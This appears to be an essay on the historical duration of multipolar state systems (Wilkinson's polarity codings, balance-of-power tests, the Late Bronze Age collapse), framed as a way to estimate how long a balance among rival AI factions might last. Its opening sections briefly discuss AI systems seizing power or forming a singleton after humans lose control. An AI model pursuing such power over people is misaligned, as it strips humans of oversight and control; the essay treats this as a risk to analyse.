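# How Long Multipolar Orders Have Lasted, and Whether AI Would Shorten Them

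## What a multipolar order is and why its length matters

In a multipolar order, several strong states coexist and none rules the rest. The textbook case is Europe from the early eighteenth century to 1914. Britain, France, Austria, Prussia (later Germany) and Russia fought, allied and bargained for about two hundred years, and none dominated for long. Scholars study such orders mainly to learn which arrangements keep the peace. How long the orders last is a separate question, and answering it could now help in judging whether very capable artificial intelligence would shorten them.

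Suppose power passed from humans to several rival groups of AI systems rather than to one. While the rivals held each other in check, people might play them off against one another, bargain with their own cooperation, or win guarantees that a single ruler would have no reason to grant. Whether people could do any of this would depend on how long the balance lasted, because all of it takes time. The envoys who ended the Thirty Years War in 1648 had been negotiating for about four years. At that pace, a balance that lasted forty years would give human governments time for several such settlements, while one that lasted a month would be too short for any.

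Weaker parties have profited from great-power rivalry before. A state whose support would give either of two rivals the advantage can keep them deadlocked, or it can side with whichever offers more. In *Bandwagoning for Profit*, the political scientist Randall Schweller (1994) calls the first kind of state a balancer and the second a kingmaker. But Fazal's *State Death*, a study of two centuries of invasion and occupation, found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are the most likely to disappear. Weak states may need a lasting balance among strong ones, but that balance does not protect them by itself. Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided Poland among themselves by 1795, and the balance between the three continued without it.

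### The basic terms

A *state system* is a set of independent polities that regularly fight, ally and negotiate with one another. Egypt, Babylonia, Assyria and the Hittite kingdom in Anatolia formed one in the second millennium BC. Ming China and the Inca empire did not form one, although they existed at the same time, because neither knew of the other. A *great power*, or pole, is a state strong enough that all others in its system must take it into account. Prussia became a great power in the 1740s, when it took Silesia from Austria and kept it, but neighbouring Saxony never became one.

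A system's *polarity* is the number of great powers in it. A system with one great power is unipolar, one with two is bipolar (as in the Cold War), and one with three is tripolar (as some observers saw the world in 1944, with the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union). Wilkinson (2004), in *The Power Configuration Sequence of the Central World System, 1500–700 BC*, uses a seven-value scale and reserves "multipolar" for systems with more than three great powers, such as that of 1815 to 1945. Many other writers apply the word to three or more, and it has that sense here.

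A system's only great power does not necessarily control the other states. Under *hegemony*, it directs them but leaves them their internal autonomy. For example, after 338 BC most Greek cities kept their own laws but followed Philip II of Macedon in war. In a *universal empire*, one state governs the whole system, as Qin governed China from 221 BC. Wilkinson also allows for a weaker position, in which other states can ignore or resist the sole superpower, and placed the United States of 2004 in this category.

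*Balancing* means arming or allying against the strongest or most threatening power. The American think tank Defense Priorities, in *Grand Strategy* (2024), distinguishes internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own strength, from external balancing, in which it finds allies. Britain did both against Napoleon, enlarging its navy and paying Austria, Prussia and Russia to fight. *Bandwagoning* means siding with the rising power or submitting to it. Schweller argues that scholars had defined it too narrowly, as giving in to a threat. He says states balance to keep what they have, but often bandwagon to get something they want, even when nobody is threatening them. Mussolini, for example, declared war on France in June 1940, when German troops were days from Paris.

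How long a multipolar order lasts depends heavily on whether states balance against a state seeking supremacy or bandwagon with it. If they mostly balance, each bid for supremacy provokes a coalition that defeats it, and the order survives. If they mostly bandwagon, one large victory brings the winner allies who help it win the next, and the order can collapse within a few years. The political scientist Stephen Walt surveyed alliances in the Middle East and Southwest Asia and found balancing far more common. Schweller concedes that nobody else had done so extensive a survey, but objects that Walt's theory concentrates on states responding to threats and neglects greedy ones.

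Conquerors have tended to expect other states to bandwagon. Napoleon said in 1811, "In five years, I shall be the master of the world", but a coalition defeated him for good four years later. His defeat is only one case, and it comes from Europe, where balancing has the best record. In China, the coalitions against Qin fell apart, and Qin conquered every rival.

Qin completed a *consolidation*, the reduction of many independent powers to few or one by conquest, submission or merger. Consolidation can also stop partway. The German lands went from about three hundred territories in 1800 to a single German Empire in 1871, with Austria outside it, while Europe as a whole remained divided.

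### Three things that can last

How long Europe's multipolar order lasted depends on whether the question is about the system of independent states, the number of great powers in it, or the survival of its members.

Europe's system of separate states has lasted longest. Von Friedeburg (2010), in *State Forms and State Systems in Modern Europe*, traces how Europe's dynasties and city-republics, all represented at the church councils of the early fifteenth century, became sovereign states. In the six centuries since, nobody has united the continent. The set of five great powers did not last nearly as long. It dominated Europe for much of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and the first part of the twentieth, until two world wars destroyed it and left two powers, the Soviet Union and the United States, each leading an alliance.

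The system outlasted nearly all of its member states. Stuurman, in *Millennium of European State Formation*, puts the number of independent political entities in Europe at over 1,000 around AD 900–1000 and about 30 in the twentieth century. Worldwide, half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, according to Fazal, although such disappearances have become rare since 1945.

Many small states survived through much of that thousand-year fall, rather than being steadily absorbed by large ones. The sociologist Charles Tilly, whose theory Stuurman discusses, held that war drove the fall, and many scholars concluded that costly armies and artillery made small states unviable. Abramson, in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), tested this by mapping European states from 1100 to 1790. To count as a state, a unit had to tax its own territory, have its own executive and be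 free of foreign military occupation. The average area of a state more than doubled between 1400 and 1790, from about 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometres, but a few very large states account for the rise. The median state shrank from roughly 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to about 300 in 1790.

Small states also survived better. Among states that had already lasted a century, a state at the upper quartile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than a state at the lower quartile. In the belt of towns running from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy, the number of states kept rising after the early thirteenth century, while elsewhere it levelled off and then fell.

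This and Stuurman's thirty states together suggest that much of the consolidation in the urban belt came after 1790, in the eighty years or so that ended with the unification of Italy and Germany. An average over a long period can hide a short and violent episode, so anyone who divides historical durations by an AI speed-up needs to know whether they are dividing the long average or the length of the short episode.

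The three answers also differ for the ancient Near East. Wilkinson finds that no state united the region's system between 1500 and 700 BC, though Egypt came closest and Assyria tried most often. The number of great powers changed over that time, with either several or just one for most of it. Egypt, Assyria and Babylonia were the most persistent large states, while Mitanni and the Hittite empire, both once very powerful, disappeared.

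People who hope to use a balance among AI systems need there to be more than one great power at any time, so that the strongest group has a rival. But a treaty with a particular group is useful only while that group exists, and the European record gives little reason to expect a treaty partner to last as long as the multipolar system.

### How multipolar orders end

The most familiar way for a multipolar order to end is for one member to conquer the others. The clearest example is Qin, which brought its whole system under a single government.

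Absorption from outside works differently, because the conqueror draws on strength that the system's members never had a chance to balance. Rome took the Hellenistic kingdoms this way, and European empires later did the same on a far larger scale. Rorotoko's *Before Colonization* (2025), an account of research on nineteenth-century states, describes dense state systems in South Asia, West Africa and Southeast Asia that the standard registers omit. If those states are counted, the world had more states in 1825 than it has today, and colonial rule then eliminated large numbers of them. Estimates of how long state systems last will therefore be too high if they are based on Europe, whose states did most of the absorbing. Outsiders can also end a multipolar order without annexing it. Von Friedeburg notes that the two powers that dominated Europe after 1945 were each wholly or partly non-European.

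Negotiated mergers are rarer. The thirteen American states gave up their separate sovereignty between 1787 and 1790 by ratifying a common constitution, but they had just fought a war on the same side, and none was a great power. Inheritance produced smaller mergers, as when the Bavarian line of the Wittelsbach family died out in 1777 and its lands joined those of the Palatinate branch. Abramson treats a true merger as the start of a new state and does not record the old states as having died, unless one plainly absorbed the other. The distinction would matter among AI systems too, because two groups might agree on a compromise between their goals and continue as one.

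A multipolar order can end in a general collapse, with no winner. After the Hittite empire fell apart around 1200 BC, Anatolia for a time had no power that mattered in the wider system. Collapse is also the ending whose date is hardest to establish, because scribes stop writing. Wilkinson has to decide whether each gap in the records means that a kingdom failed or only turned inward, and assumes it turned inward if the gap is short and there is no evidence of failure.

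Each of these endings could have a counterpart among AI systems. But an order that already spans the world has no outside powers, so absorption from outside would require a newcomer, such as a stronger AI system trained after the balance has formed.

### AI factions and the singleton

An *AI faction* is a group of AI systems that pursues common goals and competes or bargains with other groups. The simplest case would be thousands of copies of one model working together against copies of a rival model. If one faction won outright, or all of them merged, the result could be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton.

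*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition is wider than "world government". A democratic world republic or a dictatorship could qualify, but so could a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another and punish defectors. A singleton might also contain a great variety of agents pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does.

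A singleton differs from every past empire in its power to prevent threats. The Qin dynasty conquered all of China, but rebels overthrew it about fifteen years later. Bostrom suggests that a singleton with good enough surveillance might be stable forever. This makes missing the multipolar period worse for outsiders, because there might never be another.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. This trend holds over ten thousand years but is unreliable over shorter periods. The median state in Europe, for example, shrank for seven centuries. The hypothesis also doesn't specify when a singleton would form, so it is compatible with a multipolar order that lasts a week or ten thousand years beforehand.

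### Does thinking speed set the pace?

One simple view is that durations shrink in proportion to thinking speed. On this view, wars and alliances are sequences of decisions, so minds that decide a hundred times faster would finish the same sequence in a hundredth of the time. If an order lasted for time *T* among humans, and AI takes each step faster by a speed factor *k*, the same order among AI factions would last *T*/*k*. The two centuries of the five European powers would become two years at *k* = 100 and about ten weeks at *k* = 1,000.

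The opposite position is that AI would not shorten multipolar orders at all, because faster thinking would not speed up the steps that took the time. Armies had to march, shipyards had to build fleets, and conquered populations had to get used to new tax collectors before the conqueror gained anything from them.

Some published views on AI are similar to both positions but rest on different arguments. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to do much human work faster and more cheaply without giving any one actor the military means to prevail over the rest. If they are right, AI gives little reason to expect balances of power to be shorter than in the past. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" expect humanity to lose control of superintelligent AI. In some versions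 a single system seizes power, and in others humans gradually hand over control across the economy and politics. The gradual versions are more compatible with a world of several AI factions.

The "dominance doctrine" is the view closest to the proportional one, but it is more drastic. Its adherents assume that people keep control of their AI systems, and expect that once AI can do AI research, any gap between the leader and the others will widen at an accelerating rate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, thinks it plausible that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Under the proportional view, an AI order would still go through coalitions, setbacks and recoveries, but *k* times faster. If the lead compounds this way, the laggards might never have time to form the first coalition.

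## Measuring the number of great powers and dating a state system

The longest records of the number of great powers in state systems come from David Wilkinson, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. He goes through the history of each system and counts its great powers at fixed intervals. He has covered India, East Asia, Egypt, Mesopotamia and the Near East, in one case over nearly three thousand years. In all the figures from his lists below, "multipolar" has his strict meaning of four or more great powers.

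### From histories to codings

Wilkinson first sets the boundary of the system by war and diplomacy, not trade. Egypt traded with Punt, on the Horn of Africa, but apparently had no wars or alliances with it, so Wilkinson leaves Punt out of the Near Eastern system. He also leaves out Mycenaean Greece, which he treats as part of a separate Aegean system. The Near Eastern system begins around 1500 BC, when Egyptian armies pushed into Syria and connected two networks of states, one centred on Egypt and one on Mesopotamia.

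Next he compiles a decade-by-decade narrative from standard histories, recording who raided whom, who paid tribute, which vassals revolted and which kings died fighting. For the Near East he gives most weight to events in Syria and Palestine, because the large powers met there, whereas a victory in Nubia showed only that Egypt was strong in its own region.

Finally he gives the system one of seven values, which describes only the last year of each interval. The clearest account of the rules is in Wilkinson (2022), *The Power Configurations of the Central Civilization/World System in the Eighth Century*, which also shows how much judgement they require. Wilkinson settled on three great powers for AD 700, although the Arab caliphate held most of the large cities and rich provinces between Spain and Central Asia, which might suggest a unipolar system. The caliph faced a revolt in Iraq, and Byzantium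 was stirring up Armenia against him while itself paying tribute to Bulgaria.

Two of Wilkinson's series matter most here. One has 81 codings of the Near East at ten-year intervals. The other, from *Power Polarity in the Far Eastern World System 1025 BC–AD 1850* (1999), has 116 codings of East Asia at 25-year intervals.

| Value | What Wilkinson looks for | Near East, 1500–700 BC | East Asia, 1025 BC–AD 1850 |
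|---|---|---|---|
| Universal empire | One centralised state controls the vast majority of land and people | 0 | 12 (10.3%) |
| Hegemony | One state claims supremacy, and the others pay tribute or follow it | 3 (3.7%) | 11 (9.5%) |
| Unipolar | One state far outgrows the rest, but many resist or ignore it | 21 (25.9%) | 34 (29.3%) |
| Bipolar | Two states have comparable spheres of influence | 6 (7.4%) | 14 (12.1%) |
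| Tripolar | Three states do | 15 (18.5%) | 11 (9.5%) |
| Multipolar | Four or more states do | 36 (44.4%) | 32 (27.6%) |
| Nonpolar | No state behaves as a great power | 0 | 2 (1.7%) |

Multipolarity was the most common structure in the Near East, but it held less than half the time. The structure changed in 25 of the 80 ten-year steps, so the best forecast for any decade was no change. Changes became rarer, with 17 in the first half of the period and 8 in the second. More than half the codings belong to runs of at least fifty years, and Wilkinson concludes that the system was stable for longer than a generation but less than a century.

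The longest multipolar run lasted from 1050 to 930 BC. Most states in that period had no ambitions beyond their own neighbourhood and were busy with local wars or trouble at home, rather than with skilful balancing.

In East Asia, multipolarity was slightly less common than unipolarity. The longest multipolar run there lasted from AD 1025 to 1225, when the Song dynasty shared the region with strong northern neighbours. Wilkinson takes the East Asian list as evidence against the idea that multipolarity is the normal condition of a state system.

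### What counts as the end of an order

How long these orders lasted depends on how many great powers an order must have. China before its unification is the clearest example. East Asia had two or more great powers at all 18 codings from 725 to 300 BC, so if two are enough, a single order lasted more than four centuries. If an order must have four or more, the same period contains four short orders, none longer than three codings in a row. Ten of the 18 codings meet that stricter definition of multipolarity, and the gaps between them consist of four tripolar and four bipolar codings.

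Some gaps between multipolar runs reflect a change of alliances rather than the fall of a great power. The southern state of Chu was so strong that the northern states repeatedly allied against it under a single leader, and Wilkinson codes such a system as bipolar. When Chu weakened, the alliance dissolved and the system became multipolar again.

The lengths below come from counting the runs in both lists under three definitions. Each coding stands for one interval, which is 25 years in East Asia, so three codings in a row there make 75 years.

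| Great powers required | Near East: mean run | Near East: longest run | East Asia: mean run | East Asia: longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four or more | 36 years | 130 years | 73 years | 225 years |
| Three or more | 57 years | 170 years | 90 years | 250 years |
| Two or more | 71 years | 190 years | 110 years | 450 years |

The choice of definition greatly changes the estimated duration, even before any assumption about AI. In the Near East, requiring two great powers instead of four nearly doubles the mean, from 36 years to 71. At a speed factor of 100, those means would become a little over four months and about eight and a half months, and the longest East Asian run would become four and a half years.

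The lengths of the runs also vary widely around the means. Of the ten multipolar runs in the Near East, five cover only one date, while the three longest contain 27 of the 36 multipolar dates. Half of the new multipolar orders had therefore ended by the next coded date, ten years later. An order that had already lasted a few decades was likely to be among the longest.

The choice of definition should depend on the purpose of the measurement. The bottom row of the table most closely fits the needs of people who want to play AI factions off against each other. People who worry that two factions could easily make a deal that harms everyone else may prefer one of the upper rows.

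### Other sources of error

Dated codings give only the approximate length of a run. If a run has *n* codings at intervals of *d* years, and nothing changed between the dates, its true length is between (*n* − 1)*d* and (*n* + 1)*d* years. The run from 1050 to 930 BC has thirteen codings ten years apart, so it lasted between 120 and 140 years. Wilkinson is not consistent in how he measures runs. He gives this one as 120 years, the time from the first coding to the last, but gives the eight codings from 820 to 750 BC as 80 years, counting each coding as a decade.

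A bigger problem is that the list misses changes between its dates. Wilkinson's East Asian list has hegemony at 225 BC and two great powers at 200 BC, so it misses all of Qin's short-lived empire, the most famous unification in Chinese history. His earlier versions used intervals of 100 and then 50 years, which would miss even more.

Longer intervals between codings make multipolar runs look longer because they can miss short interruptions. In the Near Eastern list, the Hittites are predominant in 1310 BC, between multipolar codings in 1320 and 1300. Coding only every twenty years could miss the Hittite predominance and join the two runs. Dropping every second date from the list raises the mean multipolar run from 36 years to 51, whichever half of the dates one keeps. The East Asian list's 25-year interval therefore probably explains part of the difference between the Near Eastern and East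 Asian means.

Runs can also begin before the period a study covers or continue after it. The first Near Eastern run starts in 1500 BC because the system does, although several of its powers were older. If a run is still going when the record stops, the record shows only its minimum length. This is true of Europe's system of separate states, since nobody knows when it will end.

Scholars also often dispute start dates. Some begin the modern European system in 1495, soon after France invaded Italy, and others in 1648, with the Peace of Westphalia. Wilkinson also mentions the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein's date of 1618 and the political scientist Richard Rosecrance's date of 1740. If the order ended in 1945, it lasted 450 years by the earliest of these dates and 205 by the latest. Wallerstein would not accept either figure, because he thinks periods of hegemony interrupted the multipolar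 ones. For early China, the chronology itself is uncertain, and published dates for the start of the Zhou dynasty's hegemony range from 1122 to 1025 BC.

The last source of error is the coder's judgment. Chase-Dunn and Inoue (2017), in *Power and Size*, compared Wilkinson's codings with the territory of the largest state in each system, treating the seven values as a rough scale from dispersed to concentrated power. They expected a positive correlation, since a very large state usually means concentrated power. The correlation was 0.43 in East Asia, 0.28 in the Near East and slightly negative in Egypt before 1500 BC. These results mean that nobody could use territory to check the codings. They don't show that the codings are wrong, because territory is a crude measure of strength and the size of one state gives no information about its rivals.

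The written record may also bias the codings towards unipolarity, because much of the detail about the ancient Near East comes from the inscriptions of victorious kings, who had good reason to exaggerate. A single doubtful judgement can also break a run of dates with the same number of great powers. Wilkinson counts three great powers at AD 720, four at 730 and three again at 740, because he includes Khazaria, a trading state north of the Caucasus, at 730 but not at 720 or 740. Under a definition that requires at least three great powers, the same order lasted through the whole century.

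### Shares of capability

Some scholars prefer to measure strength directly. The best-known measure is the Composite Index of National Capability, from the Correlates of War project that J. David Singer founded at the University of Michigan in the 1960s. It combines six quantities: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. A state's score is the average of its six shares of the world total:

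*C* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄ + *s*₅ + *s*₆) / 6

A state with 10% of the world's people, city-dwellers and soldiers, and 30% of its steel, energy use and military spending would score 0.20. Anyone with the data can repeat the calculation, which is a clear advantage over Wilkinson's method. However, the scores go back only to 1816, and they can't be extended to ancient states such as Assyria because the steel and energy figures will never be available.

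The political scientist Michael Beckley has argued that the index overstates the power of populous countries because it adds up a state's gross resources without subtracting what the state must spend on feeding, policing and defending its own people. By the index, China overtook the United States in the mid-1990s, when the Chinese economy was still a small fraction of the size of the American one. Beckley proposes multiplying a country's total output by its output per person, so that a large but poor country no longer ranks above a rich one.

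The number of great powers depends on how strong a state must be to count as one, and researchers would have to decide that even if they had a perfect index of capabilities. Suppose the three strongest states hold 40%, 22% and 18% of the world's capabilities. The system is bipolar if a great power needs at least half the leader's share, but tripolar if it needs only 40% of that share. Long-cycle theorists count warships instead, but they also have to choose a threshold.

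The count of great powers depends heavily on such choices even today. Specialists disagree on the number, although governments publish their budgets, satellites photograph their bases, and economists estimate their output every quarter. In January 2025, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the unipolar world after the Cold War as an anomaly and said that a world of several great powers was returning. The Munich Security Conference titled its 2025 report *Multipolarization*, but acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether the world was unipolar, bipolar, multipolar or nonpolar.

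Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2023 that the world was neither bipolar nor multipolar, because the United States was still well ahead of China. Jo Inge Bekkevold replied in effect that there were two great powers, because only the United States and China combined a huge economy with great military strength. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, a study of past tripolar systems, adds Russia as a third. Whether Russia qualifies depends largely on how much weight to give its vast nuclear arsenal when its economy is less than a tenth the size of America's. *After Polarity* (Kopalyan 2014) considered whether American unipolarity might give way to a world with no great powers at all.

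These writers work from nearly the same facts but disagree about what counts as a great power. Historians of the Bronze Age face the same problem of definition with far less evidence. Small differences between historical durations, such as 57 years versus 71, therefore deserve little weight.

### A test of balance in eight systems

Wilkinson's lists show how often great powers coexisted. Balance-of-power theory makes the stronger claim that leading states generally balance, so one state rarely comes to dominate a system.

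Scholars built the theory on European history, so that history cannot provide an independent test. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight case studies from other places or earlier times: the Middle East in the time of Assyria, the Greek cities facing Persia, the Greek states during the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China, Rome itself, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

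They tested two predictions separately. The first, about outcomes, was that systems should usually have two or more great powers and that dominance by one should not last. The second, about behaviour, was that when one state threatened to dominate, the others should ally, arm and copy its methods. The second could hold even if the first failed, since a coalition might form and still lose for unrelated reasons.

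An alliance counted as balancing only if its aim was to stop a state that might dominate the whole system. A king who joined the rising power against a hated neighbour counted as bandwagoning, even if he thought of it as self-defence.

The prediction about outcomes failed badly. Kaufman and colleagues write that "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance". Assyria came to dominate the Middle East, the Mauryas most of India, Qin all of China and Rome the Mediterranean. In East Asia after 1300, China stood above its neighbours for most of six centuries. Persia's failure to conquer Greece is the main exception among the large bids for dominance. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), a companion article, concludes that the cases contradict any theory that predicts a general tendency towards balance.

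One likely reason is that stopping a conqueror benefits every state, including those that do nothing, so each has an incentive to leave the fighting to others. The conqueror can also buy off one opponent while attacking another. And states may not recognize which of them is the danger until it is too late to stop it.

Wilkinson's lists allow a rough check on how common balance was. In the Near East, 57 codings have two or more great powers and 24 have only one dominant state, which supports the theory's prediction. In East Asia, each category has 57 codings and two other dates are coded nonpolar, so balance was no more common than dominance.

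The Near Eastern evidence fits the theory's account of how states behave less well. Wilkinson finds that coalitions against the strongest state there often formed late and always failed. Multipolarity returned when that state had a civil war or turned inward. Counting only outcomes would make the theory look much better than it is.

The choice of cases is open to objection because several are famous for a conqueror's victory, and a sample of famous conquests will contain few cases of successful balancing. The definition of hegemony also matters. Kaufman and colleagues count control over other states' foreign policy as hegemony, and call a system hierarchical if one state dominates most of it, even when strong neighbours remain outside its control, as Parthia did for Rome. For East Asia, at least, the result does not depend on their definition, since Wilkinson's separate list shows two or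 more great powers at only three of the 23 dates it codes from 1300 to 1850.

The objections weaken any claim that dominance is the normal condition, but not the narrower finding that balance is not inevitable. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a political scientist's summary of a review essay on four books, similarly argues that the evidence contradicts the strong versions of the theory. It argues that a weak version might hold, but only by giving up the link between how states behave and how the system as a whole turns out.

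The eight cases are also better evidence about where systems ended up than about how long they took to get there. China counts as a failure of balance because Qin won, but it had at least two great powers for more than four centuries before that.

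## The Bronze Age great powers: a system that ended in collapse

The great-power system of the Late Bronze Age ended without any one power coming to dominate. From about 1500 to 1200 BC, Egypt, Babylonia, Mitanni in northern Mesopotamia, the Hittite kingdom of Hatti in Anatolia and, later, Assyria on the Tigris fought, traded and intermarried. Then, within a few decades, Hatti disappeared, Egypt began to lose its foreign possessions, and regular dealings between the courts broke down. "Multipolar" here means having three or more great powers, except in Wilkinson's codings, where it means four or more.

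### A brotherhood of kings

The best evidence of how these kingdoms dealt with one another is a cache of about 350 letters found in 1887 at Amarna, once the capital of the pharaoh Akhenaten. They date from about 1360 to 1332 BC and are written in Akkadian, the common language of Mesopotamia. Political scientist Amitav Acharya's Foreign Policy essay *Pharaohs, Maharajas, and the Making of a Multipolar World* describes the rules these rulers followed. The kings called one another "brother", gave envoys immunity and expected gifts of similar value in return for their own.

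The kings also kept track of who gave what to whom. King Burna-Buriash of Babylon told the pharaoh that three Egyptian missions had arrived without one beautiful gift, so he had sent none back. Ashur-uballit of Assyria complained that he had received less gold than the king of Mitanni, and that it was "not enough for the pay of my messengers".

Ashur-uballit cared about rank as well as gold. Assyria had been a minor vassal of Mitanni for more than a century, and he was the first of its rulers in this period to write to Egypt as one king to another. Burna-Buriash objected, claiming that an Assyria free of Mitanni should belong to Babylonia. According to Wilkinson, Babylonia eventually accepted a marriage alliance with Assyria, but Babylonians who resented it then killed their own king, and Ashur-uballit chose his successor.

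Royal marriages sealed treaties, but foreign kings sent brides to Egypt and Egypt sent none in return. In Big Think's *The late Bronze Age was the last time our world was this connected*, the archaeologist Eric Cline explains that each new king of Mitanni or Babylonia had to negotiate a new treaty with the pharaoh, which came with a new marriage.

The most famous agreement of the period is the treaty of about 1259 BC between Ramesses II of Egypt and Hattusili III of Hatti. Their kingdoms had fought about fifteen years earlier at Qadesh in Syria, which Ramesses celebrated as a victory although he had not won. In the treaty, the two kings promised never to invade each other, to help each other against enemies and rebels, and to return fugitives. The promise to return fugitives applied to an existing case, because Hattusili had seized the throne from his nephew, who had fled to Egypt.

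Hattusili also had a strategic reason to make peace. Assyria had just destroyed what was left of Mitanni and was now a dangerous neighbour. The peace lasted until Hatti disappeared, about sixty years later. In that time Ramesses married two Hittite princesses, and his successor Merneptah sent grain to Hatti during a famine.

### Equals or subjects?

Acharya sees this as a working society of great powers. He writes in Foreign Policy that Egypt had the highest status but was "by no means a hegemon", and that the system kept relations stable for roughly 200 years, at least twice as long as the Concert of Europe. He relies on Raymond Cohen and Raymond Westbrook, who studied the Amarna letters and concluded that the five empires "negotiated rather than fought".

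Wilkinson reads the same decades very differently. He codes Egypt as a hegemon in 1380, 1370 and 1360 BC, as the only great power in 1350, and as one of two, alongside Hatti, in 1340. Three of those dates fall within the period of the letters, and by his coding the system was not multipolar at any of the three, even in the looser sense.

The two accounts differ mainly over what the gifts and brides meant. Mitanni and Babylonia sent daughters to the pharaoh, and Assyria sent presents. These could count as the deference that Wilkinson requires for hegemony, but they could equally be what kings who treated one another as equals, or "brothers", gave to the richest among them.

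Millek's *Destruction and the Fall of Egyptian Hegemony over the Southern Levant* describes how Egypt imposed forced labour and taxes on the small kingdoms of Canaan and sent punitive raids there, from the reign of Thutmose III perhaps until that of Ramesses VI. The letters of the great kings show no such treatment. Wilkinson himself says that the pharaoh Amenhotep III probably bought much of the other kings' goodwill with Nubian gold. Wilkinson found nothing noteworthy in the records for the decade after 1370, yet still codes Egypt as hegemonic in 1360. "First among equals" seems a better description of Egypt in these years than "hegemon".

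But Acharya's figure of two centuries of stability is too high. Thutmose III crossed the Euphrates to attack Mitanni in about 1447 BC. A century later, while the courts were exchanging the Amarna letters, the Hittite king Suppiluliuma I overran Mitanni's vassals in Syria. In about 1235, Tukulti-Ninurta I of Assyria conquered Babylonia, carried off its king and the statue of its chief god, and ruled it through governors. Babylonia had its own king again by 1218. The brotherhood gave the kings a way to negotiate, but it did not stop them from trying to conquer one another.

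### How long it lasted

The five kingdoms usually associated with this system were rarely all great powers at once. Wilkinson's list includes all five at only one date, 1330 BC, along with a sixth power, Elam, in south-western Iran. Assyria was too weak to count at the earlier dates, and Mitanni had become too weak by 1320 BC.

Mitanni fell in stages. In the 1330s BC or slightly earlier, its king Tushratta attacked a Hittite ally in Syria, and Suppiluliuma responded by taking nearly all of Mitanni's Syrian vassals. He later stormed Carchemish, the last holdout. Assassins killed Tushratta, Hatti put its own candidate on the throne, and Assyria took part of the country. In the 1260s the remnant rebelled against Assyria, whose king, Shalmaneser I, conquered it and, in Wilkinson's account, committed genocide. Hatti apparently let this happen to placate Assyria. Mitanni had become a buffer between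 two stronger states, and Fazal found that buffer states were the most likely to disappear.

Kizzuwadna, a smaller power on the south-eastern coast of Anatolia, had dropped out of the system earlier. It counts as a great power from 1500 to 1470 BC. It then came under Mitanni's control and later Hatti's, and Suppiluliuma eventually made one of his sons its lord. The system continued without it.

How long the order lasted therefore depends on what had to survive.

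| What had to last | Dates BC | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| A connected system of independent kingdoms, until the collapse | 1500–1200 | 300 years |
| Stable diplomacy among the great kings, by Acharya's estimate | Not specified | 200 years |
| At least two great powers at every coded date | 1300–1120 | 180 years |
| Mitanni's place among the great powers, first to last coding | 1500–1330 | 170 years |
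| Egypt, Hatti and Assyria as great powers together, in their longest run | 1270–1200 | 70 years |
| Peace between Egypt and Hatti under their treaty | 1259–1200 | 60 years |

The dated lengths are measured from the first date to the last. The third row would lengthen to 190 years if each coding counted as a full decade, as in the earlier table of runs. That row is unusual because its dates continue through the collapse. At a speed factor of 100, the lengths in the table would range from about seven months to three years.

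### What fell and what survived

All three great powers of 1210 BC were soon in trouble at home. In Assyria, a son of Tukulti-Ninurta murdered him during a revolt in 1208, and two short reigns followed. About the same time, the Hittite heartland rebelled. In Egypt, the viceroy of Nubia seized the throne in 1202.

Wilkinson treats Greece as part of a separate system. *Collections* (2026), an article on the history blog ACOUP, dates the fall of nearly all the Greek palace centres to between about 1200 and 1180, after several decades of instability.

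The last known Hittite king, Suppiluliuma II, came to the throne in about 1207 BC and claimed victories in Anatolia and at sea off Cyprus. The Hittite royal records stop after him. Archaeologists now think that the royal administration emptied his capital, Hattusa, and left before it burned. Historians had long supposed that invaders sacked the city.

Outcomes elsewhere were mixed. Cline (2024), in *Resilience and Rebirth*, compares eight societies and concludes that the Hittites and the Mycenaean Greeks collapsed almost completely, the Assyrians and Babylonians proved resilient, and the Cypriots and Phoenicians changed their way of life and recovered. The Hittite viceroys at Carchemish, however, kept their own line going and claimed the Hittite kingship, and several small "Neo-Hittite" states emerged in south-eastern Anatolia and Syria. Egypt fought off its invaders, but *First evidence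 of bronze production in the Iron Age I southern Levant* notes that it withdrew from the land it had ruled there.

### Drought, raiders and broken trade

The most precise evidence for a cause comes from tree rings. *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc* (Manning, Kocik and colleagues, 2023) measured juniper timbers from Gordion, about 230 kilometres west of Hattusa. Junipers there grow less when late spring and summer are dry, and cereals need rain in the same months. A modern weather station nearby records less than 250 millimetres of rain, roughly the minimum for growing cereals, in about 6% of years, so the researchers took the narrowest 6.25% of rings as a sign of probable harvest failure.

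Farmers in the region stored enough to survive one bad year, but two or three in a row could bring famine. Between 1270 and 1135 BC, the Gordion tree rings show only one run of two or more bad years, a three-year run from 1198 to 1196, give or take three years. Hattusa was especially exposed because it was far inland, and nobody could haul enough grain there overland. Some texts suggest that neighbours such as the port of Ugarit, which had troubles of their own, also withheld shipments.

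Food had been short long before that. Archaeology's *More Evidence For Crippling Bronze Age Drought* (2013) quotes a Hittite queen who wrote to Ramesses II in the mid-thirteenth century, "I have no grain in my lands." Hatti survived for about another fifty years, so food shortage alone is unlikely to have brought it down, although three failed harvests in a row could bring down a kingdom that would survive one. The revolts in Hatti and Assyria came several years before the driest period, but carbon isotopes in the same timbers suggest that the climate had been dry since about 1230, so drought may have contributed to the revolts. Manning and colleagues themselves warn that climate alone does not cause history.

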